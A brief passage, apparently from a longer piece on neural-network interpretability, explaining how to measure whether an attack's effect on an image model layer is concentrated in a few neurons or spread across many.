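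None of this helps if the attack's effect is spread thinly over a whole layer. To check for that, researchers can scale each neuron's activation by its range on clean images, choose the ten neurons that change most on half of the images, and measure their share of the layer's total squared change on the other half. In a layer of 512 neurons, an even spread would give about 2%. If the share is 80%, studying individual neurons will capture most of the change. If it is close to 2%, directions or learned features are better units to study.
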